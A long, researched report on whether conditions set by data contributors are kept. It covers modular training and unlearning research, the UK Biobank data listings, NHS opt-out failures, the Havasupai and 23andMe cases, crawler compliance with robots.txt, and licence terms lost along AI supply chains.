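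If Joan alone withdrew, the archive would have to retrain its module without her data, because an owner can remove only a whole module without retraining. Replacing one module need not disturb the others. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), replacing an old programming module with a better one required retraining only that module and the router, and the model's other skills stayed essentially the same. But each FlexOlmo owner trained its module on 50 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and several hundred interviews come to perhaps a few million. The archive would have to pool its interviews with other collections, and everyone in the pool would need compatible terms.

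Sharing a module also reveals something about the data used to train it. When Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the openings of 10,000 documents used to train its mathematics module, it reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen them. For sensitive data, they recommend differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of noise during training. This guarantees that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of producing a particular model by no more than a set amount. It would protect Joan's privacy a great deal, but it would not give her any say over what the model is used for.

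In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train all the modules in a single run so that dangerous specialist knowledge can be switched off for users who don't need it. Across models of up to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave results close to those of a model never trained on the specialist data. The lost ability was also harder to restore by further training than one removed by unlearning.

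Switching off the module removes most of the ability, but a contributor's data still has some influence on the model, because about half the batches of specialist data in the main experiment also updated the weights that all users share. That is acceptable to a developer worried about misuse, but an archive that has promised complete removal would need something closer to FlexOlmo, where the shared weights stay fixed.

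The cleanest solution is to keep personal data out of the shared weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (2026) proposes this for AI assistants that adapt to their users. The system stores what it learns about each person separately, so it can forget someone by deleting that person's files. An archive could do something similar by keeping its interviews in a database that a model searches when it answers a question. The model could then cite Joan's interview whenever it used it, and her withdrawal would take effect as soon as the archive deleted the recording. This arrangement ties a condition on a record to particular outputs more closely than the others do. But it suits lookup better than training, since the model would learn nothing lasting from how patients describe their illness.

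### Removing influence afterwards

Most developers did not build their current models in separable parts. They can retrain from scratch without the withdrawn data, but for a large model this can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026). Unlearning is a cheaper way to attempt the same result by adjusting the trained model's weights. One common method trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, while also training it on other text to preserve its general ability.

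Researchers usually check the result by asking direct questions about the removed material and testing the model's general knowledge. Diamant and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Thaker and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, that found such benchmarks to be weak measures of progress. Their own test compared five methods on two models. Two of the methods looked equally successful under direct questioning, but when the researchers tried harder to extract the material, one held up well while much of the removed knowledge came back with the other.

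Every method the researchers tested also seriously damaged the models' answers to harmless questions on closely related subjects, even when the usual test of general knowledge showed much less damage. On one of the models, the method that best resisted extraction was among the most damaging. If unlearning several lupus interviews had a similar effect, the clinic's software might become worse at discussing lupus.

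*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) similarly points out that a model can pass the standard tests and still reveal the material when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role. In a tougher test from 2024, cited in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and briefly retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered more than 88 per cent of their earlier accuracy on the other facts, so the information had apparently still been in the weights.

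Newer methods score much higher on the standard tests. *BLADE* (2026) introduces one and tests it on a benchmark about invented authors, which is closer to a contributor's withdrawal than removing a whole subject is. When asked to forget 1 per cent of the authors, BLADE scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure combining forgetting with retained ability, and the next best method scored 0.83. But BLADE also did worse after the researchers trained the model again on the deleted material. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because training on a text teaches it to any model, even one that never saw it before.

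The fair test of unlearning is to compare the resulting model with one trained from the start without the withdrawn data. This is practical for the small models in these studies, but for a large commercial model it would require the training run that unlearning is supposed to avoid. A developer that tells Joan it has unlearned her interviews may therefore be sincere but have no good way to prove that it has. American regulators have sometimes obtained orders to delete an entire model, which removes the doubt but also discards everyone else's contribution.

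### When the contributor wants to stay

Even if the developer managed to remove every trace of Joan's data from the model, the clinic's software would go on ranking patients, and the nurse would be no more likely to check its suggestions. Withdrawal ends Joan's part in the model, but her review condition is about what other people do while she is still part of it, so keeping that condition requires control over who uses the model and on what terms.

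A developer that hosts the model has some of this control, since it can suspend a customer that breaks the terms. Modules let it be more selective. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo partly for data whose licence forbids certain uses, such as commercial ones. The developer could switch on the archive's module for a lupus charity and leave it off for an insurer. It could then limit who benefits from Joan's interviews without having to trace her influence on any particular answer.

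Once a modular model's weights are published, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model with every module switched on, including one whose owner has since withdrawn. FlexOlmo's weights are public, so its guarantee of removal holds only for people who delete the module from their own copies.

Even a developer that never releases its model sees only what customers send and what the model returns. It can tell that a clinic asked for a ranking of forty patients, but not whether the nurse read their notes before acting on the ranking. The developer could ask clinics to record how often staff overrule the software, and stop serving those that refuse, but it would then rely on the clinics to keep honest records.

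## Whether biobanks and health services kept participants' conditions

For decades, biobanks and health services have collected samples and medical records on stated terms, supplied them to researchers and companies, and relied on the recipients' honesty. Sometimes they discovered years later what the recipients had done. In some cases somebody broke a written condition. In others, the institution changed the condition or interpreted it differently, or everyone more or less kept to the wording but participants had expected something else. Few of these cases involve AI, but Joan's archive would rely on much the same forms, contracts and committees.

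### Objections that never reached the database

From late 2013, patients in England could ask their family doctor to record an objection to the sharing of information that identified them, except for their own care. The objection was addressed to the national data body, then called the Health and Social Care Information Centre. About 700,000 people objected. The Centre had no system for acting on the objections, so it went on sharing these patients' records, as it admitted to MPs in 2015. It argued that applying the objections literally might have stopped patients from getting invitations to cancer screening. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated but did not fine the Centre. In April 2016 the Centre signed an undertaking to honour the objections and to warn organisations that already had the data.

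A similar but smaller case came to light in July 2018, when a health minister told Parliament that a coding error in software from the company TPP had kept the objections of about 150,000 patients from leaving their GPs' computers. The error had lasted three years, and in that time the national body had supplied some of these patients' data for research and clinical audit. It wrote to each of them, and TPP apologised.

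These patients had set the simplest condition, a refusal, and a doctor had recorded it. They could not have noticed that the code had not been passed on. Systems of individual choices, such as dynamic consent, need every answer, not only refusals, to reach the computer that releases the data.

The objections have since become the national data opt-out, which covers research and planning but not data that the NHS considers de-identified. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports that about 60,000 more people opted out over four months. The minister, James Frith, attributed this to mistrust of Palantir, the American company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. Stan (2026), in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, reports that NHS England had conceded in July that its paperwork did not disclose that Palantir's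 staff could see identifiable patient data on the platform. Opting out of research probably does little to stop a software supplier's staff from seeing patient data, so some of these patients may have opted out because they had no better way to object.

### The UK Biobank listings

UK Biobank holds health, lifestyle and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that researchers at universities or companies anywhere in the world could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. Each research institution signs a data use agreement, called a Material Transfer Agreement, under which it may not sell the data or pass them on and must delete them when the project ends.

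On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that somebody was offering its data on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Alibaba group. According to the biobank's Oversight Committee (UK Biobank, 2026), staff then found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three seemed to offer individual participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as potential buyers, and that seller sent them screenshots. The biobank used the data in the screenshots to identify a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital.

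Digital Health News' *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) reported UK Biobank's first public statement, which said that the data had been made available to researchers at three academic institutions and that the listing was a clear breach of their contract. The investigation found that in two of the three cases, the person who took the data was not an approved researcher but someone UK Biobank had never approved. The lead researcher at Second Xiangya said that a postgraduate student who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and listed them. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee.

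The third listing, which led to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, included a screenshot of participants' code numbers that matched the Chao-Yang project. But when that project's lead researcher got a dataset from the seller and passed it to UK Biobank, it turned out that the dataset had gone to a different project, at the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the seller came to have both.

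Since August 2024 most researchers have had to work on UK Biobank's secure online platform, where its files carry a mark that prevents downloading. Researchers could still download their results, which journals need. According to the committee, the students and employees altered participants' records and then exported them, which the platform allowed because it did not recognise the altered files as UK Biobank's own. The rules forbade this, but no person or program checked the exports. The privacy campaign group medConfidential had complained about this gap in its *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) in March 2026, a month before the listings.

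UK Biobank also knew that its platform lacked output checks. The government and NHS England had already insisted on them before the platform could hold GP records, and the biobank was buying an automated system that it expected to start using in early 2027. It had put off manual checks because it estimated that they would need more than 80 full-time staff. As a result, a condition that participants had every reason to think was enforced by technical means depended on researchers' good behaviour for nearly two years.

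UK Biobank banned the hospitals and the individuals involved. Alibaba removed the listings and now searches for new ones. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. On 23 April, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to every researcher, including those who had done nothing wrong. Some researchers wrote in about missed thesis deadlines. The ICO's criminal investigators are looking into whether a third party committed an offence by obtaining or disclosing the data.

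Participants heard about this from the news or the biobank's website, because UK Biobank had agreed not to announce anything before a minister told Parliament. Emails to about 313,000 people began five days later, and letters to another 112,000 went out over the following week. The committee concluded that the delay annoyed participants more than anything else. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw, and 158 of them, about one in 2,700 of those the biobank could contact, had confirmed it. Most of the 158 wanted no further use of their data.

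The data did not include participants' names, addresses or NHS numbers. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that, according to a minister, they could include sex, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from samples. UK Biobank knows of no case in 14 years of access in which a researcher or outsider identified a participant without that person's help. That is reassuring about privacy, but participants had also been promised that only approved people would use their data, and only for approved research. Somebody broke that promise, whether or not anyone could be identified.

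### How thorough the repair was

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote to participants on 3 June to apologise "unreservedly". The board accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations, which include checking everything that leaves the platform, setting up a security team and recovering data that researchers downloaded before the platform became compulsory. The committee also warned of "a reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce them, and it wants a faster review of that danger. An output check designed to spot tables of participants would also have to deal with model weights, which look nothing like a table.

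medConfidential was scathing. In medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, it complains that the committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in a single day, and no other staff. UK Biobank's own lawyer acted as its secretary. The group also objects that the terms of reference left out more than 500 earlier incidents in which researchers had put participants' data on the internet, usually by accident. Ministers had cited Yale University's suspension over a separate breach as proof that the problem was not peculiar to China, but the committee did not examine Yale either.

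An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took the opposite view, praising the committee for looking beyond the immediate cause to the whole chain, from escalation to old downloads. Both views have some merit. The report is unusually frank for an organisation describing its own failure, and it discusses accidental publication as a continuing risk, but it does not count those incidents or identify who was responsible for them. The committee warned that it relied heavily on what the hospitals had told it and had little chance to check. Its account of the two stolen logins therefore depends on information from hospitals that had a reason to blame an outsider.

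medConfidential's complaint about definitions seems to me the most telling, so to speak, because it concerns what participants thought they had been promised. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a framework that the UK's statistics office developed for sensitive data. Under that framework "safe settings" means a secure environment that prevents misuse, and "safe outputs" means results that somebody has screened before release. The committee described UK Biobank's versions as a contract with strict security requirements and a review of researchers' publications. Neither would have stopped a student with a borrowed password.

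The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out how publicly funded holders of genomic data should decide who gets access and how those people should work with the data, and raises particular points about applicants outside the UK. It is at least partly a response to the listings. The minister who told Parliament about them said in the same statement that new guidance on the control of research data would come "soon", though that word suggests officials had already started on it. The guidance covers genomic data, but the committee described the listed data as tables of health and other measurements, and nobody could ever download UK Biobank's whole genomes. The guidance therefore tightens the rules for UK Biobank as a holder of genomes but doesn't address every kind of record that got out.

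The platform's reopening has been delayed repeatedly. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect it in early May, and Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026) said a phased return would start in September. On 22 October Collins announced that an outside security company had confirmed that the platform met its requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control NHS data.

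Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, takes the case as evidence that vetting applicants before they get the data is not enough, and that oversight has to continue for as long as anyone uses the data. This is hard to dispute after April. The case also undermines an assumption behind broad consent, that donors can safely leave decisions to an access committee. There is no sign that the committee was wrong to approve the projects, and the failures came after its decision.

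### Insurers, and research on race

The phrase "health-related research in the public interest" leaves UK Biobank a lot to interpret, but the project's early promises about insurance were much more definite. During planning, UK Biobank said on its website that insurers would not get even anonymised data. The statement disappeared in 2006, around the time recruitment began. Volunteers then received leaflets with a narrower promise, that insurers would not get any individual's information, samples or test results.

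In November 2023 the Observer reported that UK Biobank had since supplied data to several companies doing work for the insurance industry, including a Canadian firm developing AI health scores. UK Biobank replied that the data were de-identified, that the projects counted as health research, and that the earlier statement predated recruitment, so nobody had relied on it when joining. UK Biobank was probably right about the wording of the leaflet. But someone who had followed the public debate before joining could easily have remembered the stronger promise, and nothing in the later one would have told them that it had been dropped.

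The leaflet's promise protected participants as individuals, since no insurer could look up their records to set their premiums. It did not stop a company from using their data to predict other people's illnesses, as the insurer does in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, and no sanction followed. According to the committee's report, 31 participants withdrew after the press coverage of the insurers. That is far fewer than the 158 who left after the listings, but UK Biobank wrote to everyone it could reach about the listings in 2026, while most participants could only have learned about the insurers from the press.

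There is a dispute over whether a network promoting discredited theories about race and intelligence obtained UK Biobank data. In October 2024 the Guardian reported on undercover recordings in which members of the network claimed to have it. UK Biobank replied that one of them, Emil Kirkegaard, had made such claims before while still trying to get access, and that nothing the group said could be relied on. It added that participants had agreed to research that benefits society, and that findings should not cause harm, such as by perpetuating stereotypes.

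If the group did have the records, someone broke a written condition. If it did not, it could still have used results that approved researchers had published, since anyone can download summary statistics for free without an identity check. UK Biobank can refuse applicants whose projects it finds harmful, but it can't stop anyone from reading published results.

### Records collected for the pandemic

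In 2020 the government directed GPs in England to supply coded patient records to the national data body for work on COVID-19, without asking patients for consent. Instead, the law protected patients by limiting the purposes for which the organisations holding the data could use it.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London later trained a model called Foresight on the records of about 57 million people, nearly the whole population of England. It predicts the next event in a medical history, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the announcement published by the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre in 2025, described the pilot as a world first that used data "from which personal information has been stripped away".

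GPs noticed the problem. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that researchers were training an AI model on records that GPs had supplied for work on COVID-19. The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the ICO. RCGP (2025) explained that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records and wanted to be sure that nobody was using patient data "beyond its scope".

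NHS England agreed to pause the project in June 2025 while its data protection officer carried out a review. It defended the governance on the grounds that the researchers had a data sharing agreement reviewed by an advisory group of GPs, worked inside its secure research environment, and would have any results checked by staff before release. These safeguards concern the safety of the data, but the GPs had complained about whether the data were meant for this purpose. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" more effectively. That phrase could simply mean "after 2020", in which case it would cover almost any model of human illness.

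The project has not restarted, and NHS England's page still described it as paused in July 2026. The researchers have since published a preprint, but the campaign group medConfidential points out in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that it contains no results from the environment. The team had not asked anyone to check an output before the pause, and has not submitted the project for approval since. medConfidential asks what the confident statements at the launch were based on, and notes that the investigation report does not seem to be public. The ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight in response to a request, according to its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

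This was a fairly good result for the 57 million patients, and their individual choices had very little to do with it. Those who had told their GP not to share their records should have been left out of the collection, but the national opt-out does not cover de-identified data, so people who had used it may well have been in the training set. The purpose limit protected everyone. GPs could invoke it because they had legal responsibility for the data, a committee that met NHS England regularly, and the standing to ask awkward questions. Because the model had never left the secure environment, stopping the project also ended the model's use.

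Government can change the limits it sets. The purpose of the GP data collection made for the pandemic stopped Foresight, but in February 2026 ministers approved an additional purpose, the use of coded GP records by UK Biobank's researchers. In *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026), medConfidential objects that the data came from the pandemic collection and that GPs had no say because NHS England already held it.

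UK Biobank's volunteers agreed when they joined that it could follow their health through their medical records, but for years it could not get most of the GP data. The ministers' direction can therefore be defended as carrying out what these patients had asked for, despite a restriction that none of them had chosen. The objection is much stronger for people who never joined a study. medConfidential says that officials are still discussing access to records of such "unconsented cohorts", and a patient whose records went into the pandemic collection would not have signed a consent form. UK Biobank says that no GP records will reach its researchers until the new output checks are running.

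### When people expected more than the form promised

In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood samples from the Havasupai, a small tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon and has a very high rate of diabetes. The people who gave blood understood that the research was about diabetes, but the consent form gave a wider purpose, to study the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders". Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration into the Americas. The migration research was especially painful because the Havasupai hold that they originated in the canyon.

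The Havasupai found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university and asked whether the student had permission to use Havasupai blood. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued. A trial judge dismissed the claims on procedural grounds, but an appeals court revived them in 2008. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe, return the remaining samples and help with health and education. The patients in Catalona's case also went to court, but never got their samples moved.

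Whether the researchers broke a written condition depends on the study. Schizophrenia is a behavioural or medical disorder, so that research fits the form, though not what the donors were told. The study of prehistoric migration does not fit the form, because it is not about a disorder. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the research, maintained that she had acted ethically and that the consent covered it. The parties settled, so no court decided the question. An archive could run into the same problem. What an interviewer tells Joan will shape what she thinks she has agreed to, and if the form is broader, she may feel cheated even though she signed it.

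When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it had about 15 million customers, most of whom had agreed to let it use their data in research. Its privacy statement allowed customers' data to pass to a buyer in a bankruptcy or sale, and said that the statement would still apply afterward. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling genetic data without each person's express consent, and a court-appointed ombudsman doubted that customers had understood their data could be sold.

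The drug company Regeneron won the auction for 23andMe with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million, and the judge approved the sale in June 2025. TTAM promised to follow the existing privacy policies, to let customers delete their data or leave the research programme, and to restrict any future transfer of the genetic data. By then about 1.9 million people had asked 23andMe to delete their data.

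So the conditions still applied, on paper, after the company was sold. Customers could also leave before the sale closed, a remedy the Havasupai donors lacked. But the conditions survived partly by luck, because the company had put a successor clause in its privacy statement, the states objected, and the winning bidder had a personal stake in her customers' goodwill. Lovo's bankruptcy, in which the assets may include cloned voices, has attracted no such attention. Joan's archive could also go bankrupt, so her form should specify who would get her interviews and on what terms.

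### How many breaches nobody sees

The cases above came to light through an anonymous email, a question at a student's presentation, journalists, GPs who read about a project and, for the NHS objections, eventual admissions by the bodies concerned. Routine monitoring found almost none of them. The independent expert who advised UK Biobank's committee wrote that without the tip-off it might never have learned of the listings, since its existing internet searches had found none of them. The known cases are some fraction of all broken conditions, and are probably weighted towards large institutions that the press watches.

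Audits that count breaches out of a known number of projects or recipients would help show whether participants' conditions were kept, but there are surprisingly few. The figures below come closest.

| What somebody counted | Number | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions allowed to download UK Biobank data before August 2024 | About 1,500 | How many kept to their terms |
| Institutions that have not confirmed deleting the data after their contracts ended | About 700 | Whether they still have it |
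| UK Biobank projects with downloaded data still to finish by April 2027 | About 1,200 | How many will delete it |
| Patient-data breaches that NHS trusts investigated from 2021 to 2026 | 2,914 | Breaches that nobody noticed |
| Of those, breaches referred to the ICO | 409 | Why trusts kept the others to themselves |

The first two rows come from UK Biobank's committee. medConfidential combines them to conclude that about half of the biobank's customers never confirm deletion. That is right if the 700 are all among the 1,500, which the committee doesn't explicitly say. Either way, the figure counts missing confirmations, so it doesn't show how many institutions kept the data. Some of the 700 will have deleted it and ignored the reminder, and others may still have it on a forgotten server. But confirming deletion takes one email and is about the easiest condition in the contract. If hundreds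 of institutions don't do it, we can't be confident that they keep the more demanding conditions.

The hospital figures are from IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026), which adds that monitoring varies between trusts. The figures mostly reflect how often trusts investigate, so a trust that never checks who opened a record will report few breaches.

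NHS England audits organisations that receive its data. In June 2026, for example, it spent four days examining whether the cancer-testing company GRAIL and Queen Mary University of London were handling its data as their contracts require. In 2025, a follow-up review of Our Future Health, a large research programme, found that it had dealt with all but one of the NHS England audit findings. Audits like these can uncover a breach at one organisation and get it fixed, but they cover too few recipients at a time to show how common breaches are.

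In the United States, the health department's inspector general reviewed the NIH's controls on access to its sensitive data in 2019 and recommended strengthening them, but did not estimate how often researchers misuse the data. An earlier British review came closer to doing so. After a row in 2014 over sales of hospital records, Sir Nick Partridge reviewed about 3,000 releases of data by the Information Centre's predecessor and found lapses in how it had approved and recorded them. medConfidential says UK Biobank's inquiry should have met the standard of that review.

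UK Biobank's agreement has always given it the right to audit institutions, and it now intends to use that right to check that old downloads are gone. It plans a risk-based audit, concentrating on the institutions that seem most likely to have kept data. That is the sensible way to recover as much as possible, but it won't show how common the problem is. To find that out, the auditors would also have to visit some institutions picked at random, including a few that had sent in their confirmation on time.

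## Whether AI developers kept the conditions on their training data

Much of the material behind AI models is easier to check than whether a hospital deleted UK Biobank's files, which requires an auditor to go inside the hospital. AI developers took much of their data from public websites, and some published lists of what they took. Researchers have used those lists, website logs and the licence labels on public models to measure how developers treat other people's terms. These measurements miss most of what the largest companies do, because those companies rarely publish their training data. But researchers can still use them to distinguish three failures that look the same to a contributor: nobody looks for a condition, a developer knowingly violates it, or it is lost when somebody makes a copy.

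### Refusals that no program looked for

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, which had been downloaded more than two million times by July 2025. The full collection was too big for them to store, so they took a one per cent sample, kept the images with English captions, and managed to download 47.7 million of them.

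They searched the captions for copyright marks such as "©", used text-recognition software to find the same marks inside the pictures, and checked the copyright field in the hidden data that a camera or editing program saves with a photograph. They found 1.22 million images with a notice, about 2.6 per cent of those they could open, and multiplied that count by a hundred to project at least 122 million for the whole collection. Nearly nine in ten of the notices were in the hidden data, where somebody looking at the pictures would not see them.

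A copyright notice names a photograph's owner but usually doesn't mention AI, so it isn't a refusal of AI training. Photographs are copyrighted even without a notice. The 122 million images had copyright claims that a program could have found, but that doesn't mean their owners had all refused.

Watermarks are visible, but software is bad at finding them. Lee and colleagues checked 955 images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which suggests that 9 to 13 per cent of the collection has them. They then tried four detection programs. The one that did best on CommonPool's images missed about four in ten of the watermarks, and half of the images it flagged had no watermark. Developers could not have reliably excluded watermarked images with these tools.

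The clearest refusals were in websites' terms of service. Two people read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied about 45 per cent of the images in a smaller sample. About 60 per cent of the images from those domains came from sites that prohibit scraping, the automated copying of pages, though few of the bans mentioned AI. A third came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. In the EU, a ban written in ordinary prose may not count as a reservation of rights, as the photographer Robert Kneschke found when he sued LAION.

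Even these figures are uncertain, because many of the fifty domains belong to companies that store images for other websites. The relevant terms are those of the page where the picture appeared, but CommonPool doesn't record that page, so nobody can use the dataset to check them.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains that CommonPool's curators, too, released links to the images and a program that downloads them, so every user scrapes the web again. Many websites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they do and don't want, usually by name. Among images from sites whose file named GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data, 93 per cent came from sites that had barred it completely. The CommonPool program doesn't give an AI company's name when it visits, so those rules don't apply to it. Among images from sites whose file had a general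 rule for all visitors, only 3.9 per cent came from sites where that rule shut them out completely. A student downloading CommonPool could therefore collect a photographer's pictures without breaking any rule in the file, even if the photographer had barred every AI company she had heard of.

Many of the sites had barred the crawler of Common Crawl, the web archive the curators used to build CommonPool. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, so Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added the rule after the archive had copied them. CommonPool still links to the sites.

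### How fast websites closed, and how many

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains whose text went into three widely used training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in those collections that robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers from using rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent, according to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026). For the most actively maintained sites, the share reached more than a quarter. Longpre and colleagues also found websites whose terms of service and robots.txt files disagreed, so a developer could obey one and break the other.

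Later counts use different samples, so that trend can't simply be extended to 2026. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 popular pages. Sites blocked AI crawlers by name on 12.7 per cent of them, blocked all bots on another 27.2 per cent, and expressly welcomed AI crawlers on only 1.8 per cent. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, adds the first two figures and concludes that nearly four in ten sites effectively block AI. Many sites that block all bots may not have considered AI, so 12.7 per cent is the better measure of deliberate refusal.

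The remaining sites had no file or took no position on AI, which is hard to interpret. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu and Savage, 2024) reports a study of 203 professional artists, who strongly wanted tools like robots.txt. Many lacked the technical knowledge to use robots.txt or had no control over the file on the site that hosted their work. Joan would be in the same position if her archive put her interviews on a video platform, where the platform's owner writes one file that covers every uploader.

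### Crawlers that read the rule and carry on

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary in most places. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) reviews earlier tests of crawlers' compliance. One found that the major AI crawlers generally respected the file. Another found moderate compliance and attributed some apparent breaches to impostors using another crawler's name.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26 per cent of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025 were for pages that robots.txt had put off limits, about four times the company's earlier figure. Digiday reports that the share had reached 30 per cent by the last quarter. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure. It also counts every request for a barred page as a bypass, regardless of the operator's stated policy, and doesn't distinguish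 bots that never read robots.txt from bots that read it and requested the page anyway.

These figures are weak evidence about training because they combine bots with different purposes. A training crawler collects pages for a dataset, while a page fetcher loads a single page in response to a chatbot user's question. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that training crawls fell by about 15 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by bots retrieving pages for AI answers rose by about 33 per cent. The worst offender in TollBit's data, at 42 per cent, was ChatGPT-User, a page fetcher.

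PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User and two other fetchers each opened barred pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them in robots.txt. OpenAI knows about this condition and has openly decided that it doesn't count for ChatGPT-User. Its documentation states that robots.txt may not apply to the fetcher because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, whereas Anthropic states that all three of its bots obey robots.txt.

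The well-known companies' own training crawlers probably obey robots.txt most of the time, at least when they identify themselves. This protects a contributor less than it seems to, because a page that GPTBot never visited can still end up in a model's training data through someone else's dataset.

Some websites have stopped relying on voluntary compliance. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than 20 per cent of web domains, can refuse a bot's request before it reaches the site. Since 15 September 2026 it has by default blocked training crawlers and page fetchers from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service. Cloudflare said that customers who chose to block training would block Google's and Microsoft's main crawlers, since those collect pages for both search and training. A site that blocks training can therefore lose readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers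 and Wharton in which news publishers that barred AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Bots can also still evade blocking by posing as human visitors.

### Terms that disappear between dataset and application

Joan's archive would put its terms in a contract and rely on each company to pass them on. Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have measured how often developers pass on the terms of public licences, using data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models, and GitHub, where programmers share application code.

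Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application using that model. They compared the licence labels at each step. Permissive licences, which ask for little more than credit, reached the application in 95.1 per cent of cases. Each type of licence with heavier obligations did so in under 7 per cent. ShareAlike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases.

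Behavioural-use licences forbid uses like surveillance or medical decision-making. More than half of these licence labels survived from dataset to model, but only 4.2 per cent survived from model to application, the step that would take Joan's terms into the clinic. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this type, and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it. A programmer using one of those 314 applications would find no sign of the ban.

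Dropping a licence's terms doesn't always mean the developer broke them, though. Many of these applications load a model from Hugging Face by name and may never distribute a copy, so the duty to pass on the model's terms may not arise. A developer who trained under fair use may not have needed the dataset's licence. An application whose licence dropped a ban on surveillance may also have nothing to do with surveillance.

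The team's first audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), classed 35.5 per cent of about 362,000 links between models and applications as licence violations. The team got 3.2 per cent when it applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility rules to the same links, because those rules don't take account of the special terms in AI licences. Nearly 85 per cent of the violations in the first count involved a model with an AI licence and an application with a permissive one, so the 35.5 per cent figure depends on whether an application has to repeat a model's terms.

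Their evidence points to carelessness more than defiance. In 86 per cent of the violations at this step, the developer could have complied just by choosing a different licence for the application. In other cases, such as when a model was trained on data whose terms forbid commercial use, relicensing the application would not help, and the developer would have to choose another model.

AI developers mostly ignore even the requirement to give credit, which is about the mildest condition anyone can set. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked only at material under permissive licences, which still require users to keep the licence text and the copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets. When a dataset had both, about 28 per cent of the models trained on it kept the notice. When a model had a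 notice, fewer than 6 per cent of the applications using it kept that notice. But 74 per cent of the applications had their own licence documents in order, so programmers know how to do this and mostly don't do it for models and data.

Licence terms also loosen when developers adapt one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) followed families of models on Hugging Face and found that licences tended to shift from commercial terms towards permissive ones, even though upstream terms can forbid this. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who distributes an adapted version to include a copy of the agreement.

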